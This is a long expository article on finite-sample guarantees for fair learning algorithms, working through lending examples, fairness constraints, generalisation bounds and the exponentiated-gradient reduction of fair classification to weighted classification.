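# Finite-sample guarantees for fair learning algorithms

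## Fairness constraints, risk and what a finite-sample guarantee promises

A fair learning algorithm uses past cases to produce a rule that predicts an outcome while limiting how differently the rule treats groups such as men and women. Lenders, courts and hospitals apply the rule to new people, so it needs to be accurate and fair on the whole population those people come from, but the algorithm has only a sample of that population. A finite-sample guarantee is a theorem that bounds, for a sample of a given size, how far the rule can fall short on the population. Statisticians have had such theorems for ordinary prediction since Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published theirs in 1971. Most of the foundational theorems for prediction with fairness constraints date from 2017 to 2022.

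### A lending example

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) and *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) both use lending, a standard example. For each applicant, a bank has a list of features X, such as income, education and past payments, and a protected attribute S, here sex, coded 0 or 1. The label Y is 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if they would default. The theory treats the sample, n triples (X, S, Y), as independent draws from one distribution, the population. This is a strong assumption for a bank, which learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its records leave out the applicants it turned away.

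A predictor h turns an applicant's data into a decision, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Its risk is the probability of a wrong decision on a new applicant, P(h ≠ Y), where Y is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 otherwise. The best decision depends on the regression function η(x, s) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, S = s), the chance that an applicant with features x in group s repays. A bank that knew η and cared only about errors would approve exactly when η exceeds 1/2. It would still make mistakes, since an applicant with η = 0.7 has a 30% chance of defaulting.

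Risk is usually measured differently when the outcome is a number, such as the amount repaid. *A Minimax Framework for Quantifying Risk-Fairness Trade-off in Regression* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020) defines risk as the average squared distance between the prediction and the regression function, so the regression function has zero risk. A risk of 0.1 therefore means different things in different theorems.

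### Three definitions of fairness

Most of the theory concerns three constraints on h:

- **Demographic parity:** P(h = 1 | S = 1) = P(h = 1 | S = 0).
- **Equal opportunity:** P(h = 1 | S = 1, Y = 1) = P(h = 1 | S = 0, Y = 1).
- **Equalized odds:** P(h = 1 | S = 1, Y = y) = P(h = 1 | S = 0, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

Take 200 applicants, 100 from each group, and suppose for the moment that they are the whole population. Two rules decide on their loans.

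| Group | Outcome | Applicants | Approved by rule A | Approved by rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 1 | would repay | 60 | 36 | 48 |
| S = 1 | would default | 40 | 4 | 8 |
| S = 0 | would repay | 30 | 27 | 24 |
| S = 0 | would default | 70 | 13 | 14 |

Rule A satisfies demographic parity because it approves 40 people in each group. It violates equal opportunity because it approves 60% of the good payers in one group and 90% in the other. Rule B approves 80% of good payers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds, but it violates demographic parity because its overall approval rates are 56% and 38%. If rule B approved 7 of the 70 defaulters in the second group instead of 14, it would still satisfy equal opportunity but not equalized odds.

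Agarwal and colleagues repeat two known criticisms of demographic parity. A rule can satisfy it by deciding carefully in one group and at random in the other, provided the approval rates match. Parity also excludes the perfect rule whenever repayment rates differ. Here, approving exactly those who would repay means approving 60% of one group and 30% of the other.

Exact equality is usually too strict a requirement, so theorems cap a measure of unfairness at ε. The measure differs between papers. Zeng and colleagues use the difference between the two groups' approval rates, which is 0.18 for rule B. Agarwal and colleagues use the largest distance between a group's approval rate and the overall rate, which is 0.09 for rule B. With two groups, the second measure equals the first multiplied by the larger group's share of the population, so a cap of 0.05 can be up to twice as strict on the first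 measure as on the second. For numerical predictions, Chzhen and Schreuder compare whole distributions, using a measure that is zero exactly when demographic parity holds.

### Fairness on the sample and fairness on the population

Suppose the bank's sample holds 9,000 men and 100 women, and suppose its rule approves 30% of men and 30% of women in the population. The rule is exactly fair in the sense of demographic parity. Each measured approval rate is an average of zeros and ones with variance 0.3 × 0.7 divided by the group's size, and the variances add, so the standard error of the measured gap is

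√(0.21/9,000 + 0.21/100) ≈ 0.046.

A roughly normal quantity lands more than 1.96 standard errors from its mean about one time in twenty, so this rule, though fair, shows a gap above 0.09 about that often. Nearly all of the sampling error comes from having only 100 women. Adding a million men would leave the standard error at 0.046, but keeping the original total and sampling 4,550 people from each group would bring it below 0.01.

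The normal approximation rests on a central limit theorem that Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, proved for the measured parity gap. They replace the approximation with a Bayesian calculation when either decision was given to fewer than 30 people in the group or fewer than 30 outside it. The example, with about 30 approvals among the 100 women, is right at that limit. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues also calculate that if a rule refuses 90% of everybody, their test at the 5% level cannot detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35 people, even if all of them are refused.

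For a guarantee that holds at every sample size, the usual tool is Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent quantities lie between 0 and 1, then for any t > 0

P(|sample average − true average| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to a failure probability δ and solving for n gives n = ln(2/δ)/(2t²). *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) applies this formula to the rate at which labels are biased against a group, and gets 184 examples for an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence. At the same confidence, an error of 0.02 requires ln(40)/0.0008, or about 4,600 members of the group. A bank whose applicants include 100 women in every 9,100 would need records on some 420,000 people. The number is this large because the inequality holds for every possible approval rate; at a rate of 30%, the normal approximation gives about 2,000 members of the group. But the bank wants to estimate the gap between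 two groups' approval rates. To do so within 0.02 by this method, it must estimate each rate within 0.01 and split the failure probability between the two estimates, which takes about 21,900 people per group.

Equal opportunity is harder still to measure, because it depends only on the applicants who would repay. The simulation in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020) has a minority group of 20%, a positive label for 20% of each group, and true acceptance rates among positives of 95% and 90%. Estimating that difference of 0.05 to within 0.01, with 95% probability, took at least 96,000 labelled examples. So many were needed because only 4% of them, or 3,840, are positives from the minority group. For audits with groups of unequal size, *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows how to choose the group sizes that give a test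 the best chance of detecting unfairness.

### Why choosing a rule from the data needs a stronger bound

These calculations all assume that the bank fixed its rule before it looked at the data, but a learning algorithm picks its rule because the rule looks good on the sample. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) illustrates the danger with a textbook example, a classifier that memorises the label of every training point and answers 1 everywhere else. If half of all points have the label 1, its error is zero on the sample and one half on the population.

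Memorising the sample can also make an unfair rule look fair. Suppose a rule identifies each person in the sample by their exact features and approves 30% of the men and 30% of the women, but outside the sample it approves every man and no woman. The difference in approval rates is zero in the sample but one in the population, provided no two applicants have identical features.

Selection also causes problems in less extreme cases. Suppose the bank compares 100 rules on its sample of 9,000 men and 100 women, and each rule's true approval rates are 35% for men and 25% for women. Each rule has about a 1.4% chance of showing a gap below 0.01 in the sample. If the rules' sampling errors are independent, the bank has about a 75% chance of finding at least one such rule, even though every rule has a true gap of 0.10.

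The remedy is a bound that holds for all candidate rules at once, called uniform convergence. With m rules, the chance that at least one estimate is off by more than t is at most the sum of the individual chances, so Hoeffding's bound becomes 2m exp(−2nt²). The required sample size therefore grows only logarithmically with m. Estimating a group's approval rate within 0.02 for a thousand rules simultaneously takes about 13,200 members of the group, and for a million rules about 21,900. If every measured risk is within t of the true one, the rule with the lowest measured risk has a true risk within 2t of the best in the class, because the measured risks of the selected rule and the best rule can each be off by t.

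Linear rules and decision trees form infinite classes, for which m is useless. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem by comparing the sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size. Only the decisions on those 2n points matter, so two rules that agree on all of them count as one. The number of distinct patterns of decisions depends on the VC dimension of the class. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) defines this in the standard way, as the size of the largest set of points on which the class realises every possible labelling. Straight lines in the plane can split three points, not all on one line, in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. In general, linear rules on p features have VC dimension p + 1. A class with VC dimension d produces at most (2en/d)^d patterns on 2n points, once 2n is at least d,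 and this bound replaces m.

*When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) compares the two resulting margins of error. For a rule fixed in advance, the true risk exceeds the measured risk by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), with probability at least 1 − δ. For a rule selected from a class of VC dimension d, the margin is √((8/n)[d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)]). Linear rules on ten features have d = 11. With δ = 0.05, the margins are 0.013 and 0.29 among the 9,000 men, and 0.12 and 1.9 among the 100 women. Since no error rate exceeds 1, the last margin gives no information. The bound is deliberately conservative in small samples, but the comparison still gives a fair idea of how much selecting a rule from a class, rather than fixing it in advance, widens the margin for a small group.

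Rademacher complexity measures the same freedom more directly, and most of the fairness theorems use it. Attach to each of n points a random sign σ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and ask how well the best rule in the class H can match the signs. In the version of Agarwal and colleagues, with the worst choice of points z,

Rₙ(H) = sup over z₁, …, zₙ of E[ sup over h in H of |(1/n) Σ σᵢ h(zᵢ)| ].

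A single rule that approves everyone matches 100 random signs only by luck, and its complexity is about 0.08. The class of all possible rules can approve exactly the points with a plus sign, so its complexity stays above one half however large n becomes. If a class can fit pure noise, there is no reason to trust its good fit to the data. For a class of VC dimension d, the complexity is at most a constant times √(d/n) (*Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning*, 2021). Theorems therefore tend to assume that the complexity shrinks like n^(−κ), usually with κ = 1/2.

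For fairness the important change is in what n stands for. Agarwal and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class has a measured approval rate in group s within

2R(H) + 2/√nₛ + √(ln(2/δ)/(2nₛ))

of its true rate, where nₛ is the number of sample members in that group and R(H) is the complexity for nₛ points. For the 100 women the last two terms alone come to 0.34, more than the approval rate the bank wants to know. For equalized odds nₛ shrinks further, to the number of people with a given group and a given label.

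Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found that trained models do lose fairness between the sample and the population. They trained neural networks on COMPAS, a data set on reoffending among US defendants, and measured the parity gap on training and test data. The two gaps differed noticeably, especially with few training examples, and some methods meant to improve fairness doubled the difference compared with ordinary training. With sex as the protected attribute, one method's parity gap on test data fell from 0.056 at 250 training examples to 0.026 at 2,500. Another method's gap stayed near 0.10 throughout, which sampling error alone cannot explain. When they drew half of every training batch from each sex, the second method's gap dropped to 0.008 at 2,500 examples.

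Laakom and colleagues define population unfairness as the average gap over fresh samples, not as the gap in the population, and this affects how to read their bounds. By that definition, an exactly fair rule scores above zero, about 0.037 in the example of 9,000 men and 100 women.

Their bounds also replace the size of the class with the amount of information that the trained model carries about its training data, and they grow looser as the groups become less balanced. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) similarly proves that a parity gap measured on the training data carries over to the population if this information grows more slowly than n and neither group's share of the population vanishes. Neither condition gives a bank with 100 women in its records a way to learn more from those records.

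### Four kinds of result

Papers on fair learning use the word "guarantee" for results that differ a great deal in strength.

The weakest guarantees concern only the optimisation. Finding the best fair rule on a sample is a computational problem, and a convergence theorem bounds the number of steps an algorithm needs to come close to the solution. Agarwal and colleagues prove such a bound for their exponentiated-gradient algorithm. The sample size does not appear in it, so it would hold even for a sample of twenty applicants, and it implies nothing about applicants outside the sample.

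A generalisation bound makes that connection by limiting, for a given n and δ, the difference between sample and population for whichever rule the algorithm returns. Agarwal and colleagues also give such a bound. Apart from optimisation error, the risk exceeds that of the best fair randomised classifier built from the class by at most a term of order n to the power −κ, and the unfairness exceeds the cap by at most a term of order nₛ to the power −κ. However, the benchmark is the best rule in the class the user picked, which may itself be poor, and the bound may be too loose to be informative at the available sample size, as it was for the 100 women.

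A learning rule is consistent if its risk converges to that of the best predictor as the sample grows. In the fair version, the target is the best fair predictor, and the unfairness must converge too. Even without a fairness constraint, some rules are not consistent. *Statistical Learning Theory* describes a population in which every point has the label 1 with probability 0.9. The rule that copies the label of the nearest training point errs about 18% of the time at every sample size, while the best rule errs 10% of the time. A majority vote among the k nearest neighbours is consistent for every distribution if k grows without limit but more slowly than the sample size n. However, a consistency theorem gives no rate of convergence, so we cannot use it to determine whether 10,000 applicants are enough.

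Minimax optimality compares a method with all permitted competitors, using each method's worst expected error over a specified family of populations. The minimax rate is the smallest such error that any permitted method can achieve with n examples, up to a constant. A lower bound shows that no permitted method can beat this rate, and an algorithm that attains it is optimal. Of the four results, only this one can show that a shortfall is unavoidable, though the shortfall may still be large. For ordinary classification, Zeng and colleagues cite a minimax rate of n to the power −1/12 when η has bounded slope and there are ten features. At that rate, even an optimal method needs about 4,000 times as much data to halve its error. The result also depends on the chosen family, and another method may do much better on an easier population.

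### Risk and fairness together

Chzhen and Schreuder require an estimator's unfairness to stay below the permitted level and its risk to stay below a stated bound, each with high probability. Either requirement alone is trivial to meet.

If fairness were the only requirement, a predictor could refuse every applicant. A constant predictor like this satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds on every population, and it needs no training data. But it misclassifies 90 of the 200 applicants in the table, an error of 45%, compared with 20% for rule B. Any good ordinary learning algorithm can achieve low risk, but it doesn't limit how unequally the groups are treated.

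The two halves also have to refer to the same benchmark. Suppose the features reveal perfectly who will repay. The bank can then reach zero error on the 200 applicants, with approval rates of 60% and 30%. Under exact demographic parity, it must approve the same number in both groups. Its best option is to approve between 30 and 60 in each, which gives 30 mistakes in total, an error of 15%. The constraint causes this error, and more data can't remove it. If a theorem compared a fair algorithm with the perfect rule, the algorithm's excess risk would therefore be at least 15 points however large the sample. Measured against the best fair rule, the perfect but unfair rule has an excess risk of minus 15 points, so a method could beat the benchmark by breaking the constraint. For this reason, Zeng and colleagues use excess risk over the fair optimum plus a penalty for exceeding the disparity cap.

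## Reducing fair classification to weighted classification

The exponentiated-gradient algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues, whose guarantee covers both risk and fairness, reduces fair classification to repeated runs of an ordinary learner. A bank, for example, can keep its existing software for logistic regression or decision trees and add a short outer program that runs it many times on the same applicants with different weights. The existing software needs no information about the fairness constraint.

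Earlier methods had drawbacks that the reduction avoids. Some built the constraint, often in a weakened form, into one family of classifiers, such as support vector machines. Their guarantees typically held only under strong assumptions about the population. Others worked with any classifier by altering the training data or adjusting a trained classifier's outputs. Altering the data often left substantial unfairness. Adjusting the outputs does not always give the most accurate fair rule, and it requires each new applicant's S at decision time, whereas the reduction uses S only during training.

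### Constraints the method can handle

The method accepts any constraint that is a linear inequality on conditional moments. A conditional moment is an average over some part of the population,

μⱼ(h) = E[ gⱼ(X, S, Y, h(X)) | Eⱼ ],

where gⱼ takes values between 0 and 1. The quantity gⱼ may depend on the rule h, but the event Eⱼ, which picks out the part of the population, may not. For demographic parity gⱼ is simply the decision h(X), and the events are "S = 1", "S = 0" and "everyone". They give the two groups' approval rates μ₁ and μ₀ and the overall rate μ. With a disparity cap ε, parity becomes four inequalities:

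μ₁ − μ ≤ ε,  μ − μ₁ ≤ ε,  μ₀ − μ ≤ ε,  μ − μ₀ ≤ ε.

Equalized odds gives eight inequalities of the same kind, with events such as "S = 0 and Y = 1", and equal opportunity needs only the four with Y = 1. The American "four-fifths rule" for hiring can also be written this way. It requires every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate, which for two groups means 0.8μ₁ − μ₀ ≤ 0 and 0.8μ₀ − μ₁ ≤ 0.

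Calibration and its close relative predictive parity do not fit the reduction. Predictive parity requires that the same share of approved applicants repay in each group, so it conditions on approval, which depends on the rule. As a result, when a bank mixes two rules, the repayment rate among the approved is not generally the average of the two rules' rates. Suppose one rule approves 10 of 100 applicants, all of whom repay, and another approves 90, of whom 45 repay. If a fair coin decides which rule to use, the expected approval rate is 50%, midway between 10% and 90%. But on average 27.5 of the 50 people approved repay, which is 55% rather than the 75% midway between the two repayment rates. The algorithm needs mixtures to average exactly, so it cannot use this quantity. A bank could still require that at least 80% of the approved repay in each group, with the figure fixed beforehand. The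 share of a group's applicants who are approved and repay must then be at least 0.8 times the share who are approved, and both shares are ordinary moments.

A user can impose several definitions of fairness at once. If they contradict one another, the guarantee becomes empty.

### Mixtures of rules

The algorithm returns a randomised classifier Q, which draws a rule from a distribution over the class H and applies it to the applicant. Q's error and approval rates are weighted averages of the individual rules' rates, so finding the best fair Q is a convex problem, which is usually not true of finding the best single fair rule.

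Mixing can also lower the error. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives a small population in which only two deterministic rules satisfy demographic parity, "approve everyone" and "approve no one". Both err half the time, while a randomised rule that satisfies parity errs 3/8 of the time. These error rates arise, for instance, with two equally large groups. Members of the first group all have the same features, and half of them repay. The features split the second group into two halves, which repay 75% and 25% of the time. A deterministic rule must approve all or none of the first group, so to satisfy parity it must do the same for the second. A randomised rule can approve the better half of the second group and approve each member of the first with probability 1/2.

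### From multipliers to example weights

On a sample, the algorithm replaces the true error and approval rates by measured ones, and it loosens each cap by a slack τₖ to allow for sampling error. Each constraint k then gets a Lagrange multiplier λₖ ≥ 0, a price per unit of violation, and the prices enter the objective together with the error:

L(Q, λ) = measured error of Q + Σₖ λₖ (v̂ₖ(Q) − ε − τₖ),

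where v̂ₖ(Q) is the measured left-hand side of inequality k.

Once the multipliers are fixed, minimising L is ordinary classification with unequal costs. Take demographic parity, and let λ₁ be the multiplier on μ₁ − μ ≤ ε minus the multiplier on μ − μ₁ ≤ ε, with λ₀ the same difference for the other group. Approving one more person from group s raises that group's measured approval rate by 1/nₛ and the overall rate by 1/n. After multiplication by n, the approval therefore adds

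λₛ/pₛ − (λ₁ + λ₀)

to the objective, where pₛ is the group's share of the sample. Any cost for a wrong decision comes on top.

Suppose the two groups' shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and the multipliers are λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₀ = −0.1. Because the multipliers sum to zero, approving someone adds 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 to the loss in the first group and subtracts 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 from it in the second. A wrong decision adds 1.

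| Applicant | Cost of refusing | Cost of approving | Weight | Label given to the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 1, would repay | 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 1 |
| S = 1, would default | 0 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 0 |
| S = 0, would repay | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| S = 0, would default | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A cost-sensitive learner takes the two cost columns and returns the rule in H with the lowest total cost. Software that accepts weighted examples can do the same if each example's label is the lower-cost decision and its weight is the difference between the two costs. In the smaller group, a wrongly refused repayer now counts three times as much as a wrongly approved defaulter. Larger multipliers can reverse a label. With multipliers of 0.3 and −0.3, approving a defaulter from the smaller group costs 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the learner receives that person as a positive example with weight 0.5.

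These costs move the approval threshold. With the multipliers in the table, a learner with access to η and S would approve members of the first group when η exceeds 0.5625 and members of the second when η exceeds 0.25. If S is not among the features, the threshold depends on the probability of each group given the features. For an applicant equally likely to belong to either group, the two adjustments average to −0.1875, which gives a threshold of about 0.41.

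### The game and the loop

The right multipliers depend on the data. If they are too small, the rule stays unfair, and if they are too large, it makes more errors than fairness requires. Agarwal and colleagues find them by setting up a zero-sum game in which a classifier player chooses Q to minimize L and a multiplier player chooses λ to maximize it. The multipliers can sum to at most B, a bound the user sets. Because L is linear in Q and in λ, the game has an equilibrium, a pair from which neither player gains by changing its choice. The algorithm looks for a pair from which neither can gain more than a tolerance ν.

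It does so in a loop:

1. Every constraint has a score θₖ, which starts at zero, and its multiplier is λₖ = B exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σ exp(θ)), with the sum running over all the constraints.
2. The cost-sensitive learner returns the rule hₜ with the lowest total cost at these multipliers.
3. The program forms a mixture Q̂ that gives equal weight to every rule found so far, and it averages the multipliers used so far.
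4. It computes how much each player could still gain against the other's average. The multiplier player's best move is to put all of B on the most violated constraint, or to set every multiplier to zero if Q̂ violates none. Finding the classifier player's best move takes another call to the learner. If neither gain exceeds ν, the program stops and returns Q̂.
5. Otherwise each score θₖ changes by a step size ω times the amount by which hₜ exceeds the loosened cap on constraint k. The change is negative if hₜ is within the cap. The loop then returns to the multipliers.

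With two groups, demographic parity and B = 10, all four multipliers equal 2 in the first round. Within each group, the multipliers for "rate too high" and "rate too low" cancel, so the first rule is the ordinary unconstrained classifier. Suppose it approves 60% of the larger group and 35% of the smaller, or 55% overall. With a step size of 0.1 and no cap or slack, the score for "smaller group's rate too low" rises by 0.02 and the score for "larger group's rate too high" by 0.005, while the two opposite scores fall by the same amounts. The net multipliers become λ₁ = 0.02 for the larger group and λ₀ = −0.08 for the smaller. The loss for approving someone therefore rises by 0.085 in the larger group and falls by 0.34 in the smaller.

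The next rule will approve more of the smaller group. If it approves too many, step 5 pushes the multipliers back. The individual rules can stay unfair in one direction or the other for the whole run. Only their average comes close to satisfying the constraint, so the algorithm returns a mixture of them.

### How many calls the loop needs

Theorem 1 of Agarwal and colleagues bounds νₜ, the larger of the two possible gains after t rounds:

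νₜ ≤ B ln(K + 1)/(ωt) + ωρ²B.

Here K is the number of inequalities, and ρ is the most by which any single rule in the class can exceed or fall short of a loosened cap. The proof uses a known result on regret, the difference between a player's total gain and that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Over t rounds, the exponentiated-gradient update keeps the multiplier player's regret below B ln(K + 1)/ω + ωρ²Bt. The classifier player has no regret because it gives the best reply in every round. Dividing by t gives the theorem.

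A large step size shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. Setting ω = ν/(2ρ²B) lets each term take half the tolerance, and the loop then ends within 4ρ²B² ln(K + 1)/ν² rounds. For demographic parity with two groups, K = 4 and ρ is at most 2. With B = 10 and ν = 0.01 the limit is

16 × 100 × ln 5 / 0.0001 ≈ 26 million rounds.

Each round calls the learner once to find a rule, and the stopping test calls it again. At one second per call, the 26 million calls for the rules alone would take about ten months. The value ρ = 2 is pessimistic. With group shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and no cap or slack, no rule can violate parity by more than 0.8, which lowers the limit to 4.1 million rounds.

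Real runs take far fewer calls. Agarwal and colleagues give no call counts for their experiments, but AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, publishes a worked example on the Adult data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. With logistic regression as the base learner and equalized odds for sex and race together as the constraint, the run took 29 calls. Test accuracy fell from 84.6% to 83.4%. The average difference in true and false positive rates fell from 0.093 to 0.024 between the sexes, and from 0.068 to 0.025 between the two racial groups.

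AIF360's code calls the Fairlearn library, whose version of the algorithm differs from the one in the theorem. Fairlearn starts with a step size of 2, while the theorem's setting for the example above would be 0.000125. After each round, it solves a small linear program to find the best mixture of the rules found so far, instead of weighting them equally. By default, it runs for at most 50 iterations.

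The rest of the theory still holds after these changes. The population guarantee applies to any pair within ν of equilibrium, however the program found it, and the stopping test measures that distance directly. The 26 million rounds are a worst-case upper bound for problems that fit the description. A run that reaches the iteration limit before it passes the test has only the weaker guarantee that corresponds to the gap it had reached.

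### From the sample to the population

Theorem 2 combines three sources of error: sampling, the bound B on the multipliers, and stopping the loop before exact equilibrium. Let Q* be the most accurate randomised classifier that respects the cap on the population. Then, with high probability,

error of Q̂ ≤ error of Q* + 2ν + O(n^(−κ)),

violation by Q̂ ≤ ε + (1 + 2ν)/B + O(nₛ^(−κ)) + O(n^(−κ)).

The second line applies to demographic parity and group s, and the O terms omit constants and powers of ln(1/δ). The terms in ν come from early stopping, 1/B comes from the bound on the multipliers, and the rest is sampling error. More computation can shrink the first two, but reducing the sampling error requires more data.

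The proof starts from uniform convergence over the rules in the class. A mixture's rates are averages of its rules' rates, so the same bound covers all mixtures, and randomising does not loosen it. The measured approval rates of Q* may differ somewhat from the true ones, but the slack ensures that Q* still satisfies the loosened constraints on the sample. A near-equilibrium has a measured error at most 2ν above that of any mixture that satisfies those constraints, including Q*. Going back from the sample to the population adds the sampling error a second time, so the fairness bound contains the slack twice.

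The two sampling terms differ because the error is estimated from all applicants, but a group's approval rate is estimated only from its own members. Equalized odds also divides each group by outcome, so each rate is estimated from even fewer people. If the smaller group has 2,000 members and a tenth of them default, its false positive rate is estimated from 200 people.

The term 1/B arises because the multipliers are capped at B. A violation of size v therefore adds a penalty of at most Bv to the classifier player's loss, while violating a constraint can reduce error by at most 1, so v cannot exceed 1/B at equilibrium. With B = 10 and ν = 0.01, the optimisation alone may leave a violation of 1.02/10, or about 0.1, which is as large as many of the disparities a user would want to remove. Raising B to 102 lowers this possible violation to 0.01, but the worst-case number of rounds grows with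 the square of B, to 2.7 billion.

The figure of 0.1 is usually too pessimistic, because the proof bounds the saving in error by 1 only for convenience. The actual saving is the amount by which the measured error of Q̂ falls below that of the best mixture satisfying the constraints. It cannot exceed the increase in sample error from imposing the constraints. If that increase is about one percentage point, as the accuracies in AIF360's example suggest, the remaining violation is at most about 0.003.

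Sampling error is the bigger problem. The appendix of Agarwal and colleagues gives explicit constants, so we can calculate the theorem's guarantee for a bank with 10,000 applicants, 8,000 from one group and 2,000 from the other, at a total failure probability of 5%. Ignoring the complexity of the class makes the bounds tighter, but the returned classifier's error may still exceed that of Q* by 0.07 because of sampling and by another 0.02 because of early stopping. For the smaller group, sampling adds 0.23 to the permitted violation and optimisation adds 0.1, so that group's approval rate may differ from the overall rate by 0.33 more than the cap allows. Reducing the sampling part of the violation to 0.02 would take about 1.35 million applicants, 270,000 of them from the smaller group.

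Theorem 3 sets the tuning parameters so that optimisation error shrinks as fast as sampling error. The tolerance ν falls like n^(−κ), B grows like n^κ, and the number of rounds grows like n^(4κ). With the usual κ = 1/2, the number of rounds grows like n², so doubling the sample quadruples the number permitted and doubles how many people each call to the learner handles.

### If the learner is only approximate

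The theorems assume that each call returns the rule with exactly the lowest weighted error. For most useful classes, no efficient algorithm does this. In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, which minimise a smooth substitute for the number of mistakes.

If every call to the learner returns a rule within β of the lowest cost, the argument for Theorem 1 still works with β added to the bound. But β is measured on the scale of the multipliers. Suppose B = 10 and the full weight falls on the constraint that the smaller group's approval rate is too low. With group shares of 0.8 and 0.2, approving someone then adds 10 to the cost in the larger group and subtracts 40 in the smaller, so the average example has a weight of about 16. A learner that misses the lowest cost by 1% of the total weight is off by 0.16, which is sixteen times the tolerance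 of 0.01. The stopping test uses the same learner, so it can miss this error and compute a gap smaller than the true one.

Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, analyse the loop with an approximate learner and find that the gap shrinks like one over the square root of the number of rounds, the same order as in 2018. Their main contribution is to extend the method to outcomes with many classes, where there may be no single favourable decision and parity has to hold for each class. This adds inequalities, but the worst-case number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of their number. With two groups and ten classes there are 40 inequalities instead of four, and the worst-case number of rounds rises by a factor of 2.3 if B, ν and ρ stay the same. They compared their algorithm with six others on seven multi-class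 and three binary data sets, and found fairness improvements of up to 92%.

*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) uses the same saddle point and the same reduction to cost-sensitive learning for many classes, and also bounds risk and unfairness for finite samples. Both works extend the reduction to more problems, but neither changes the basic dependence on the number of rounds or the size of the smallest group. Algorithms for fair regression and for fair learning under privacy requirements also use this scheme.

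### Setting the slack

The guarantee holds as stated only if the slack τₖ is at least as large as the sampling error, which depends on the Rademacher complexity of the class. Agarwal and colleagues assume that this complexity is at most C n^(−κ) and use C to set the slack. A usable C exists for linear rules with bounded coefficients. For large neural networks or boosted trees, the available bounds are often so large that the slack exceeds 1, and the constraint then excludes no classifier. For example, with a VC dimension d of 1,000 and n = 2,000 people in the smaller group, √(d/n) is already 0.71.

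In practice users pick the slack by hand, often setting it to zero. If the slack is too small, Q* may violate the fairness constraints on the sample, and the algorithm may choose a less accurate mixture instead, so the guarantee comparing its error with that of Q* fails. The fairness bound still holds, and even tightens, as long as some mixture satisfies the sample constraints. For demographic parity, one always does if the class contains a constant rule. If the slack is too large, the error guarantee holds but the fairness bound loosens. The algorithm will use the extra slack whenever unfairness lowers the error, so the bank gets a less fair classifier than its data could support.

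*Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) instead derives the form of the best fair classifier, then builds classifiers whose fairness guarantee holds at a finite sample size for every population. It also gives a minimax analysis of the excess risk.

### Whether a lottery is acceptable

A bank that uses the mixture Q̂ decides some applications by random draw. Fairlearn's documentation warns that repeated predictions for the same person may differ and describes this as intended. If each application gets a fresh draw, an applicant with a 30% chance of approval who applies five times has an 83% chance of being approved at least once.

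Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, also object that randomised classifiers are hard to test and debug, and that they conflict with the principle that similar people should receive similar decisions. But people often accept a lottery as fair if they think the mechanism is fair. This defence of randomisation seems stronger for allocating scarce places than for loans, because a bank is supposed to have reasons for refusing one.

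A deterministic rule can imitate a randomised classifier. Approving everyone whose approval probability is above one half can fail badly, because if everyone has a 51% chance of approval, the rule approves everyone. Hashing works better. A fixed function turns each applicant's features into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random, and the bank approves the applicant if their approval probability is at least that number. The same features always lead to the same decision, while the group rates stay close to those of the randomised classifier. With 10,000 equally common types of applicant in each group, a bound from Cotter and colleagues implies that three chosen rates are all within about 0.04 of the original, with 95% probability over the choice of hash function. If many applicants share identical features, there may be no deterministic rule that comes close. For example, when a tenth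 of a group has the same features and a 50% chance of approval, any fixed decision about them can shift the group's rate by 0.05.

In experiments on six data sets, the randomised classifiers were mixtures of three to five linear models, trained to give a protected group and the whole population similar true positive rates at several false positive rates. On the law school test data, thresholding at one half changed the fairness measure by up to 0.11, while hashing changed it by up to 0.03. On COMPAS, thresholding did slightly better than hashing.

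However, hashing can lead to different decisions for similar people. Two applicants whose incomes differ by a dollar may get unrelated numbers, and *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) proves that the method is almost as unfair to similar individuals as possible. Cotter and colleagues suggest grouping similar applicants before hashing, which makes decisions within a group more consistent but loosens the bound on the rates.

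Agarwal and colleagues offer grid search as a simpler way to get a deterministic rule. The equilibrium mixture contains only rules that are best replies to the equilibrium multipliers, so a single call to the learner at those multipliers can return one of them. Grid search tries many values of the multipliers, calls the learner once for each, and lets the user choose the rule whose balance of error and unfairness they prefer. For demographic parity with two groups, the two cost adjustments, weighted by the group shares, always sum to zero, as with 0.125 and −0.5 in the table. The search therefore has only one dimension, and trying 50 values takes 50 calls. The theorem's guarantee no longer applies, because a single rule from the mixture may be less accurate than the mixture or violate the constraint. In the small population described earlier, for instance, no rule on any grid satisfies parity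 except the two constant ones.

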